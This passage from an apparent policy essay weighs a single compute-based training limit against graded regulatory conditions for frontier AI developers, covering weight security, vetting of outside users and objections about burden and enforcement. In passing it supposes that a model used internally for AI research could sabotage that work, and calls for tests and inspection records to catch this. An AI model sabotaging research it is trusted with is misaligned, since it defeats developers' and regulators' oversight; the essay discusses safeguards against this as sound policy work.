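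Without inspectors, a limit on training may be the only early line that outsiders could realistically check. Frontier training occupies huge numbers of chips for weeks or months, which cloud companies and chip suppliers may notice. They could estimate the computing power used but not the finished model's score, so a checkable limit would have to use computing power, as the state laws' definitions do, instead of *L*. Such a limit would sometimes cover the wrong models.

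A bright line at public launch, however easy to check, is a poor choice for anyone whose real concern is research.

### The case for several graded lines

The case for several lines starts from the fact that different dangers begin on different days. A model is worth stealing when it exists, can affect its successor when staff put it to work, and can help a stranger only when the stranger gets access. One line would be too late for some of these dangers or needlessly early for others. A developer could instead have to meet a separate condition at each stage:

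- before the model exceeds the best public one, protect its weights to a set standard;
- before staff use it for AI research, test it for sabotage and give inspectors records of how they use it;
- before outsiders use it for their own work, vet them and set enforceable limits on that work;
- before the public gets it, show that outside testers have tried and failed to get past its most important safeguards.

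Each condition can be a clear rule fixed in advance. The steps between stages (a first research task, a first outside user and a first unvetted customer) also make good focal points because they are changes in kind. How strict each condition is can then depend on measured effects. For example, an access program with weak security might need more inspections at 40 members than a well-protected one at 400.

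Several lines take more work to write and enforce than one, and each gives companies something else to lobby about. A small developer may struggle with paperwork that a large one can hire people to handle. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is more plausible for Google than for a new company with thirty employees. Thresholds that exempt weak models would help, but not if a small company's model was unusually good.

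A more serious objection is that graded duties may not restrain anyone. A company could file every report, pay for every audit and build the next model as quickly as before. A schedule of duties counts as restraint only if it sets a point at which the developer has to stop and gives someone outside the company the power to enforce it. Lawmakers should set that point before any developer gets close to it, because by then the company with the most to lose from stopping would also have the best information about whether it should.
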